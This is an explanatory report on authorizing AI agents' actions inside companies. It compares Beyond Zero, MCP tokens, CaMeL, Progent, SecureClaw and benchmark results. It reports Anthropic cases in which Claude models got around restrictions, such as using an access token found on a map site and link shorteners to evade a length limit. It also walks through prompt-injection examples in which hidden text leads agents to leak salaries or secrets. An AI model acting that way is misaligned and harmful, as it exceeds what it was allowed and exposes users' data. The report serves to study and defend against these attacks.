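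If the payroll agent uses its own credential, the database cannot identify the user behind a request. Karp points out that such a service needs permission to read any resource a user might name, which violates least privilege, and says that many services work this way. Unless the payroll agent itself checked each request against her permissions, her assistant could ask for the chief executive's salary and the database would return it, making the payroll agent a confused deputy.

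The assistant could instead pass on her token. The database would then limit the answer to the 200 salaries. But the finance department's agent would hold a credential that might also open her mail and files, and the database's log would record her as the reader even if an agent had made a mistake.

A better credential would name her, her assistant and the payroll agent, and allow only what all three may do, so her assistant could not obtain the chief executive's salary. Naming every party in a request is an old idea, since Lampson and colleagues had already considered requests that involve a user, several machines and several programs.

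However, even a complete record of the chain does not show that she wanted the request. A conventional program makes the same query each time she clicks the same button, and its owner can inspect the code to see what it will be, but an agent composes its own requests. In the hostile email example, the record would correctly name her and her assistant, but not the stranger who supplied the instruction.

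Little is publicly known about how many companies use each of these arrangements. Karp comments on common practice but gives no count. The survey of US federal leaders that Route Fifty reported groups agents with applications, devices and cloud services, so it does not show how many agents had their own identities or narrower permissions than their users. In 2026, NIST was still asking how organisations should identify and authorize agents.

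### Only what the task needs

Least privilege would limit the damage from a misled agent, but someone has to decide in advance what each task requires. If the woman from human resources can open 40,000 files and a task needs six of them, an agent with her full permissions can open 39,994 files it does not need. The company could restrict the agent to one folder of 300 files, but the agent could not finish the task if one of the six were in another folder.

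She could approve each additional file herself. This is reasonable for one or two, but if the agent asks 50 times a day, she will probably start approving requests without reading them. Her approval would then restrict the agent little more than her own permissions already do.

The number of requests is also a problem for the systems that check them. Valente and Zalewski write that Google's older infrastructure is strained by having to authorize tens of millions of simultaneous machine actions per second, several times Zanzibar's peak load in 2018. Their abstract, however, refers to mediating only thousands of human and machine decisions per second, so the larger figure may count something different. An outdated approval can also do more harm when requests come faster.

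High volume also makes unusual behaviour harder to recognise. In NIST's example, the alert threshold is 100 personnel records a day. An agent that opens one record a second would pass it in less than two minutes, perhaps on a task that the woman from human resources gave it. The company could set a higher threshold for agents, but only if it can distinguish the agent's requests from hers. This is a practical reason to give agents their own identities even when they act entirely on a user's behalf.

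### Agents that work around a restriction

An agent can also exceed what its user wanted when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. The models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in a tool for fetching web pages.

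PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". When a restriction kept the model from completing a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in the configuration file of a local government's map site and used it to request data directly from the server. In another, several models used free link-shortening services to avoid a limit on the length of web addresses.

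Like Salesforce in the Drift theft, the map server accepted a working token without checking who was using it. An employee who found the token might have ignored it or not known what it was for, but to an agent trying to finish a task, it was another way to get the data.

These cases show that such behaviour happens, but not how often. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. PyTorchKR explains that Anthropic runs a single test task hundreds or thousands of times, which brings out rare behaviour. As far as Anthropic knows, none of the cases involved customer data or its internal systems, and it considers the real-world impact minimal.

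The cases are therefore only indirect evidence about agents inside a company. But the tasks included web searches, data collection and form filling, which resemble ordinary office work. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, though it acknowledges that users give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

When a server refuses a request, a conventional program usually reports an error, but an agent may look for another way to get access, as an intruder would. A forgotten server or an unprotected copy of a database is therefore a greater risk once agents work inside the network, even if every employee is honest.

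### Putting the check outside the agent

A rule that an agent must not open salary files without permission is more reliable if a separate component enforces it before the request reaches the file. If the rule is only an instruction to the agent, a hostile email can mislead the model into breaking it, or the model may put finishing the task first.

Anthropic added a check of this kind after earlier incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, which checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Rijo reports that after the October cases, Anthropic said its new tooling blocked every case the company had described. Anthropic still switched off live internet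 access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that the tooling was reliable.

A check outside the model can still measure the wrong thing. The fetch tool enforced the length limit on web addresses, but it measured only the short address it received, not the long one that address led to. The check must also cover every route to the data, which is the first requirement of complete mediation. Otherwise, an agent may find a route the check misses.

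In the hostile email example, the mail server and the file server were both outside the agent and covered the routes it used, but they still let the salary data out. Checks outside an agent can keep it within its permissions, but to stop it from misusing those permissions, they would also need to account for what the user asked for, what the agent has already read and where it will send the result. Google proposes roughly this in Beyond Zero.

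## How can each action of an agent be checked, and how well do the methods work?

Beyond Zero is Google's plan to extend BeyondCorp by deciding access for each action rather than for each application. While BeyondCorp checks whether an engineer may enter the code review site, Beyond Zero would check whether she, or an agent working for her, may read or export a particular document at that moment. Valente and Zalewski want the same check to apply whether the request comes from a web page, another program or an agent's tools.

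This would bring the unit of checking close to the "object" of the 1975 paper, which could be a single file.

### Fixed rules with an AI layer above them

Valente and Zalewski call the fixed rules the "floor". These rules apply to every access, and people can verify them in advance. A reasoning engine above the floor, made up of a set of AI models, assesses what is hard to put into a rule, such as whether a request fits a person's work that week. The system then allows the request, denies it or issues a challenge.

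In a challenge, the system requires more evidence before it grants access. The user may have to explain why she needs a file, touch her security key, take a selfie or get a manager's approval. A containment, which is more severe and lasts longer, withdraws some or all of a user's access. In some cases only the security team can restore it, perhaps after interviewing the user and her manager.

AI models are too slow to research each request while the user waits, so they label employees and documents in advance. They draw on personnel records, project assignments and the documents themselves to produce labels, for instance that an employee is working only for customers A, B and C, or that a document is highly confidential. The fast part of the engine compares these labels when someone requests access. A slower part examines a series of actions and might detect that someone has opened 500% more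 files than her colleagues. She has already opened them by then, so the slower part can limit only what she does next.

For agents, the system also collects the user's prompts, the agent's plan and its tool calls. A tool call is a model's request to run a function, such as one that sends an email, with particular inputs. In principle, the system can then compare what the agent does with what the user asked for. The mail server and file server in the hostile email example did not have this information.

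### The SalesGenie example

Valente and Zalewski illustrate the design with SalesGenie, an imaginary internal agent that is allowed to read sales reports. While working for a salesperson, it tries to query a strategic planning document in Google Drive. The request passes the BeyondCorp check because both the agent and the salesperson have valid identities and certificates and are allowed to read sales reports.

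The Beyond Zero check uses more facts. The salesperson handles only financial services customers in the Northeast and has recently tried to open other material unrelated to that work. The document has the highest confidentiality label, and normally only the strategy and finance teams open it. A policy requires anyone who opens such data to have a work assignment that calls for it.

She has no such assignment, so the system requires her to confirm that she intended the agent to make this request and to get approval from the team that owns the document. She fails both challenges. If the slower analysis also finds signs that she has tried to take data out of the company, the system contains her.

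The request fails mainly because of a fixed rule that highly confidential data requires an assignment. The AI models are used mainly earlier, to label the document and the salesperson's job. This design is easier to audit than one in which a model judges each request, but a wrong label produces a wrong decision.

The example also assumes that the document's access list lets SalesGenie read it. Valente and Zalewski don't mention this list, which Drive would check in any case. They argue that ordinary lists are too coarse, which is often true in practice, but here the company could limit the list to the strategy and finance teams, and Drive would refuse SalesGenie without any help from AI.

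The hostile email is a harder case because the woman from human resources has a good reason to use the salary file. Comparing her job with the file's label would let her assistant open it. To block this, Beyond Zero would have to compare the assistant's action with her request, which was only for a summary of job applications. Valente and Zalewski include this kind of comparison in the design but give no results for it.

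### Objections to AI decisions

InfoQ's *Beyond Zero: Google Publishes Successor to BeyondCorp* describes the reaction on the forum Hacker News as largely sceptical. Critics argued that access control should be a hard boundary and that AI judgements are harder to predict, test and audit. A tester can confirm that a fixed rule blocks a given request every time, whereas an AI model may treat two requests differently because of a small change in wording.

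The design adds the AI layer to fixed rules rather than replacing them. If the layer could only add refusals and challenges, its mistakes would be limited to annoying honest users and missing attacks that the rules would have missed anyway. However, Valente and Zalewski also foresee using it to remove controls, and there its mistakes would weaken security. For example, it might skip the security key when the same person appears at the usual time and place. They also describe permissions that grow as well as shrink as needs change.

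The engine is also a new target. It processes logs, prompts and documents, some of which contain text from outsiders, so hidden instructions could conceivably reach the models that judge requests. The fixed rules would still block whatever they forbid, but they would not stop the system from restricting an innocent employee's access if an attacker made her look suspicious.

Labels that the system prepares in advance can also go stale, like BeyondCorp's device tiers. People have to remember to update project assignments, whereas software supplied much of BeyondCorp's device data. Suppose a manager moves an employee from customer A to customer D on Monday but doesn't record the move until Thursday. In the meantime, the system challenges the employee's legitimate requests for D's files and still approves requests for A's. She can answer the challenges, but the mistaken approvals continue until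 the record is updated.

Some of the warning signs are weak as well. In one of Valente and Zalewski's examples, an administrator attracts suspicion by looking up basic questions about a system he should know. An intruder with a stolen account might do this, but so might an administrator just back from a holiday. Valente and Zalewski don't give a false alarm rate. If 10,000 employees and their agents each made 1,000 requests a day, wrongly challenging one request in 10,000 would still mean 1,000 mistaken challenges a day.

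Few companies could build such a system. InfoQ quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, who supports the paper's goals but calls it aspirational and notes that some components do not exist yet. He tells other companies, "You aren't Google and don't try to be." A company that keeps its customer records in Salesforce, for instance, can't apply its own check to each record unless Salesforce lets an outside policy engine decide on access. Valente and Zalewski ask software suppliers to support this.

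Google has published very little evidence that Beyond Zero works. Adkins and Ramamoorthy wrote in July 2026 that early internal prototypes and deployments were detecting access abuse and protecting intellectual property better, but they gave no numbers and no comparison. They promised further papers with data from the implementation. In October, *What is Beyond Zero?* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) still pointed readers to the first paper, and no later one seems to have appeared by early December.

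### An AI judge in front of each tool call

Google now offers customers a smaller version of the same idea as a preview feature of its Gemini platform (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*). Before each tool call runs, an AI model compares it with the user's request and with rules that a customer's legal or compliance staff write in ordinary language. If the call fails either comparison, the software replaces it with a denial message.

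In Google's example, a finance team's agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the controller and blocks one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete some drafts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user didn't ask for it. The same comparison could stop the salary leak, since summarising job applications doesn't require the salary file.

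Google warns that the verdicts may vary and advises customers to review them in a trial mode before enforcing them. The judge also does not evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it produces them. Because the judge does not check tool calls in these responses, the feature alone does not provide complete mediation for an agent that uses streaming.

An attacker who can try repeatedly benefits when the judge's verdicts vary. Suppose the judge catches 99% of hostile calls and the attacker sends 100 differently worded emails. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets past the judge is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers raised attack success rates above 90% against most of the defences they tested, including guards built from language models. Pogorelec reports no error rate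 for Google's judge.

### Tokens for one service

A check at the tool interface can also use ordinary tokens. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. An MCP server offers tools, such as one that searches files, and an MCP client in the agent's software calls them.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 version of the standard, sets out how a client gets access. Here is roughly how it would work for the human resources assistant and a file server.

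1. The assistant sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points the assistant to a login service. The refusal can also list the permissions the request needs, called scopes, such as "files:read".
2. The assistant opens a browser window, in which the woman from human resources logs in and approves the access.
3. The login service issues a token for this one server.
4. The assistant attaches the token to every request. Each time, the server must verify that the token is valid and that the login service issued it for this server.

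Restricting each token to one server limits the damage if the token leaks. A malicious MCP server that receives a user's token can't use it to open the user's mail, because the mail server must reject tokens meant for another service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids an MCP server from passing on a token it received. If the server needs data from another service, it must get a separate token from that service's login system.

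The July version also addressed clients that use several login services. An attacker who controls one service might trick the client into sending it a login code or token from a legitimate one. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, the client must now check which service issued a response whenever the response names its issuer. Under the protocol's list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a client also must not reuse credentials from one login service with another.

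Authorization is optional in MCP, and these rules cover only HTTP connections. A server that runs as a local program and exchanges data directly with the client should instead take its credentials from its environment, which can easily bring back ambient authority. The rules also recommend short-lived tokens but set no maximum lifetime, so a server that relies on the token alone can still act on outdated permissions.

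A scope may be much broader than a task. The "files:read" scope could cover all 40,000 files that the woman from human resources can open. If the assistant later needs to change a file, the server replies with the name of the missing scope, and the assistant requests a new token that includes both the old scopes and the new one. Including the old scopes avoids asking her again for permissions she has already granted, but the token becomes more powerful as the work goes on.

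MCP authorization would not stop the hostile email attack, because the user has approved the assistant's access to the files. The assistant's request for the salary file carries a valid token, like its other requests.

### Agents that act for other agents

MCP's ban on passing tokens along solves only part of the payroll problem, in which an assistant asks the finance department's payroll agent about wages in Lisbon. The payroll agent may not forward the token it received from the assistant. But the MCP rules do not require the separate token it uses for the database to be limited to what the assistant's user may see. If that token covers all 5,000 employees, the payroll agent can still become a confused deputy.

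*The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, argues that existing methods handle one step of delegation better than many steps or several people. It would check each action against the agent's identity, its assigned task and the sensitive resources that any agent in the chain has already accessed. This access history can only reduce the chain's remaining permissions. For instance, once the payroll agent has opened a salary record, both it and the assistant might be barred from contacting outside web addresses.

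A token's scopes tend to accumulate under MCP, while Cloudflare's rule gradually takes powers away from an agent. This would prevent the salary leak, but it could also block harmless replies, as strict labels on the assistant's output could. An agent might have to finish its outside correspondence before it loses the powers it needs, or handle it in a new task.

Any such check needs a common way to state who is acting for whom. Valente and Zalewski want each request to name the agent, the user who controls it and the task. They hope NIST's work on agent security will speed up standards for this. But in its 2026 paper on agent identity and authorization, NIST asks how organisations should handle them and sets no requirements, so a buyer can't use the paper to test a supplier's product.

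### A plan that hostile text cannot change

Another approach keeps hostile text away from the part of the agent that decides what to do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this with two language models. One receives the user's request and writes a plan, a short program that lists the tool calls. The other extracts information from emails and documents but can't call tools. An ordinary program called the interpreter runs the plan and makes the calls. *CaMeLoT* (2026) traces the two-model arrangement to an earlier proposal by Willison.

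For the job applications, the plan might be to fetch the new messages, have the second model summarise each one, and show the summaries. The hidden paragraph reaches only the second model. It can spoil a summary, but it can't add a step that opens the salary file, because the first model has already written the plan.

Hostile text can still change the values in a plan. If the user asks the agent to send an offer to the address in an application, whoever wrote the application chooses the address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it. The interpreter applies the security policy to these labels before every tool call (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025). The labels work like those of the ADEPT system but apply to single values, so a reply that contains no salary data would not need the salary file's label, even if the agent had opened that file earlier.

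CaMeL has trouble with tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. If a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, no model can write the full plan until the email has been read. *ActGov* (2026) describes a related difficulty for policy-based defences. The agent must often take the legitimate targets of its actions from outside data while ignoring hostile instructions in the same data.

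Researchers have since built on CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies it to multi-agent systems, so that outside text stays untrusted when agents pass it to each other. CaMeLoT adds formal rules about the order of events, and software can verify a plan against these rules before the plan runs.

### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and puts a program between it and its tools. The program checks every tool call against a list of rules about the tool's name and inputs, and blocks any call that no rule allows. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called this principle of denying access unless it is explicitly allowed "fail-safe defaults".

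A list of allowed actions that suits every task would allow too much, so an AI model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the work proceeds. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email. At first the agent may only search for that email. The to-do list asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes allowing three more tools. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rule so that the agent can post only to that user.

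Suppose one of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. This may lead the AI model to propose a rule that allows the forwarding, but a separate logic program checks whether each proposed change allows any new calls. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, while any expansion needs approval from a person or from a setting the company has chosen. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, 6% of changes needed approval.

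The logic program can't distinguish good expansions from bad ones. In this example, the three useful tools and the forwarding tool all come from instructions in an email, so the approver has to tell them apart. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent governs only tool calls, so it doesn't cover the text of an agent's answer. An agent could still give the user a false account number, and she might then make the payment herself.

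### Keeping sensitive data away from the agent

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) assumes that an attacker may control the agent completely, so it limits what the agent can read as well as what it can do. When the agent reads an invoice, a gateway keeps the original and returns a reference number and a short summary with details such as the supplier, amount and due date. The agent can use the summary to plan and the number to attach the invoice to an email, but it never sees the rest of the text.

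To send the email, the agent submits a request. A policy engine checks the complete request, including the recipient and the version of the invoice, and its approval applies only to that exact request. A separate program sends the email only if the approval is recent, has not been used and matches the request, so the email doesn't go out if the agent changes the recipient after approval.

This deals well with the problem of remembered authorization results, because no general permission carries over from one action to the next. The approval resembles the single-use tokens that NIST suggests for high-risk applications.

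Ma and Schmid attacked the approval step with forged, altered and reused approvals. SecureClaw refused all 25 hostile requests and accepted all four legitimate ones. However, the design assumes complete mediation rather than creating it. Ma and Schmid state, citing the 1975 paper, that every sensitive read and external action must go through the gateway or the executing program. If a company forgets one route, or the gateway fails to recognise a field as sensitive, the guarantee no longer holds.

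### Results on the benchmark

AgentDojo contains simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. Each test hides an attacker's goal in data that the agent reads during an ordinary task. The benchmark scores the user's task and the attacker's goal separately.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports the original CaMeL figure and Progent's effect on ordinary tasks. Ma and Schmid ran all three systems on the same AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

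| System and test | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the system | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, original test | Not reported by Singh and Srinivasa | 84% and 77% |
| Progent, original test with GPT-4o | 39.9% and 1.0% | 79.4% and 76.3% |
| CaMeL, test by Ma and Schmid | 31.5% and 0% | 70.1% and 29.9% |
| Progent, test by Ma and Schmid | 31.5% and 3.8% | 70.1% and 60.8% |
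| SecureClaw, test by Ma and Schmid | 31.5% and 0.6% | 70.1% and 60.8% |

In Ma and Schmid's 629 attack cases, about 198 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, 24 against Progent, four against SecureClaw and none against CaMeL. All three systems clearly reduce this kind of attack, but they differ much more in how many ordinary tasks they make the agent fail. With CaMeL, the agent failed more than half of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise do, compared with about one in eight with each of the other two.

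CaMeL's result with GPT-4o mini is probably a poor guide to its performance penalty with current models. CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program before it sees the data, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the penalty will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Ma and Schmid also built one of the systems they compared and had to adapt the others to their test.

Singh and Srinivasa note that Progent's original result comes from a setting that automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, though Shi and colleagues also tested other settings. The drop from 39.9% to 1.0% therefore shows that the AI model usually wrote good rules, but it does not test the approval step that supports Progent's guarantee.

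On the Agent Security Bench, another set of attacks on tool-using agents, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9% in its developers' test. In a different setup with 2,000 cases, SecureClaw reduced attack success from 91.7% to 0%. It still completed 88.9% of the users' tasks in that setup, partly because it suggests a safe alternative after a refusal, such as saving a draft for the user to confirm. In a test of 50 cases, these suggestions raised completion from 70% to 86%.

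Fixed checks add little delay. Ma and Schmid measured about 15 milliseconds for a policy check, compared with 500 to 2,000 milliseconds for a language model response. An agent that makes 50 tool calls would wait less than a second in total for fixed checks, but 25 to 100 seconds for an AI judge that takes as long as an ordinary model response.

### Attacks that stay within the rules

Most of the remaining failures are actions that the rules allow. All four successful attacks on SecureClaw in AgentDojo used permitted actions. Three directed the action at the wrong person or account, or exploited a missing check on its context, and the fourth applied the action to the wrong object.

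*NOMOS* (2026) turns a company's written policies into fixed checks on tool calls and tests them with two AI models. Without the checks, 44% to 47% of the banking attacks succeeded. With them, no banking attack that the benchmark counted led to a harmful tool call. But hidden instructions still diverted payments to the user's existing payees, which the benchmark did not count as a successful attack. In one travel case, the agent emailed a user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned in the request, which the written policy did not forbid.

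A low attack rate therefore depends partly on what the benchmark counts and on what somebody thought to forbid. *Bounded Agents* (2026) found the same weakness in a system for delegated permissions, where four of the cases it analysed (22%) came from a missing rule about a combination of tools. According to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), fixed policies catch everything they forbid, but they may block legitimate work and don't protect against harm they don't describe.

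Who writes the policy also matters. *Only What You've Signed up For* restricts the actions a model can produce to those in a policy chosen before the attack begins. With correct policies, none of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded in any of the four settings. The agent completed somewhat fewer tasks in three settings and more in travel. When an AI model chose the policies, attackers who could refine their attempts succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios and in none of those in the other three settings. People think policies through more carefully, but a company can't have someone write one for every task an agent does each day.

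Rules that check only a request's destination leave a particularly large gap. Singh and Srinivasa asked a coding agent to upload a status report to an approved service. Hidden text contained an instruction to add a secret from the agent's configuration files. A sandbox that blocked all network access stopped the leak but also the legitimate upload. When they let a trusted program outside the sandbox deliver any request to an approved destination, uploads worked again, but the secret was delivered too.

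Checking the content helped only partly. A filter that searched for complete lines from the configuration files let all the legitimate work through, but it missed two attacks that sent the secret value without the rest of its line. A separate test used a check that allowed only an exact, agreed text for the report. This check blocked both attacks, but it also blocked two harmless reports that differed from the agreed text only in formatting. When the check was changed to ignore such differences, it let the harmless reports through and still blocked the attacks.

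The experiments used one small AI model and tasks that Singh and Srinivasa wrote themselves, so the numbers do not predict how often this would happen in a company. But the experiments show that two controls together can be weaker than one alone. The sandbox had blocked every leak until the delivery program gave approved requests a way around it.

### The methods and the four requirements

None of these designs meets the first requirement by itself, because each covers only the routes that pass through it. The requirement is especially hard to meet when agents can run typed commands. Singh and Srinivasa point out that a check on tool calls can examine only the text of a command, while a sandbox can detect which files and connections the command uses but not what the agent is trying to do. A company that lets its agents run commands therefore needs both tool-call checks and a sandbox.

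The designs only briefly address the second requirement, which covers startup, recovery and maintenance. Ma and Schmid require SecureClaw to keep its record of used approvals after a crash, since an attacker could otherwise use them again. Valente and Zalewski don't explain what happens to requests when the reasoning engine is unavailable. If everything above the floor fails open, an attacker has a reason to overload the engine. If it fails closed, an outage could stop both employees and agents.

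The table compares the designs on the other three requirements.

| Design | Every access | Source of the request | Changes of authority | What it can't judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond Zero | Each action, in applications that support it | User, agent and device | As current as the prepared labels | Whether unusual work is legitimate, unless it asks somebody |
| MCP authorization | Each HTTP request to a server that uses it | A token for one server | Possibly not until the token expires | Whether the user wanted the request |
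| CaMeL | Each tool call in the plan | The origin of each value | Left to the tools' own checks | Whether the information it extracts is true |
| Progent | Each tool call | Left to other systems | Updates rules for the task, not the user's account | Harm within permitted calls, and text in answers |
| SecureClaw | Sensitive reads and external actions, if all go through it | Logged-in user and session | A new approval for each action | Whether a permitted action suits the task |

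Unlike the others, CaMeL's entry for the source of a request records where the information came from rather than who is asking. The 1975 requirement did not include this because programs then did not normally take instructions from the documents they read. A company using an agent needs both facts. The login shows that the assistant works for the woman from human resources, but only the origin of the web address shows that a stranger supplied it.
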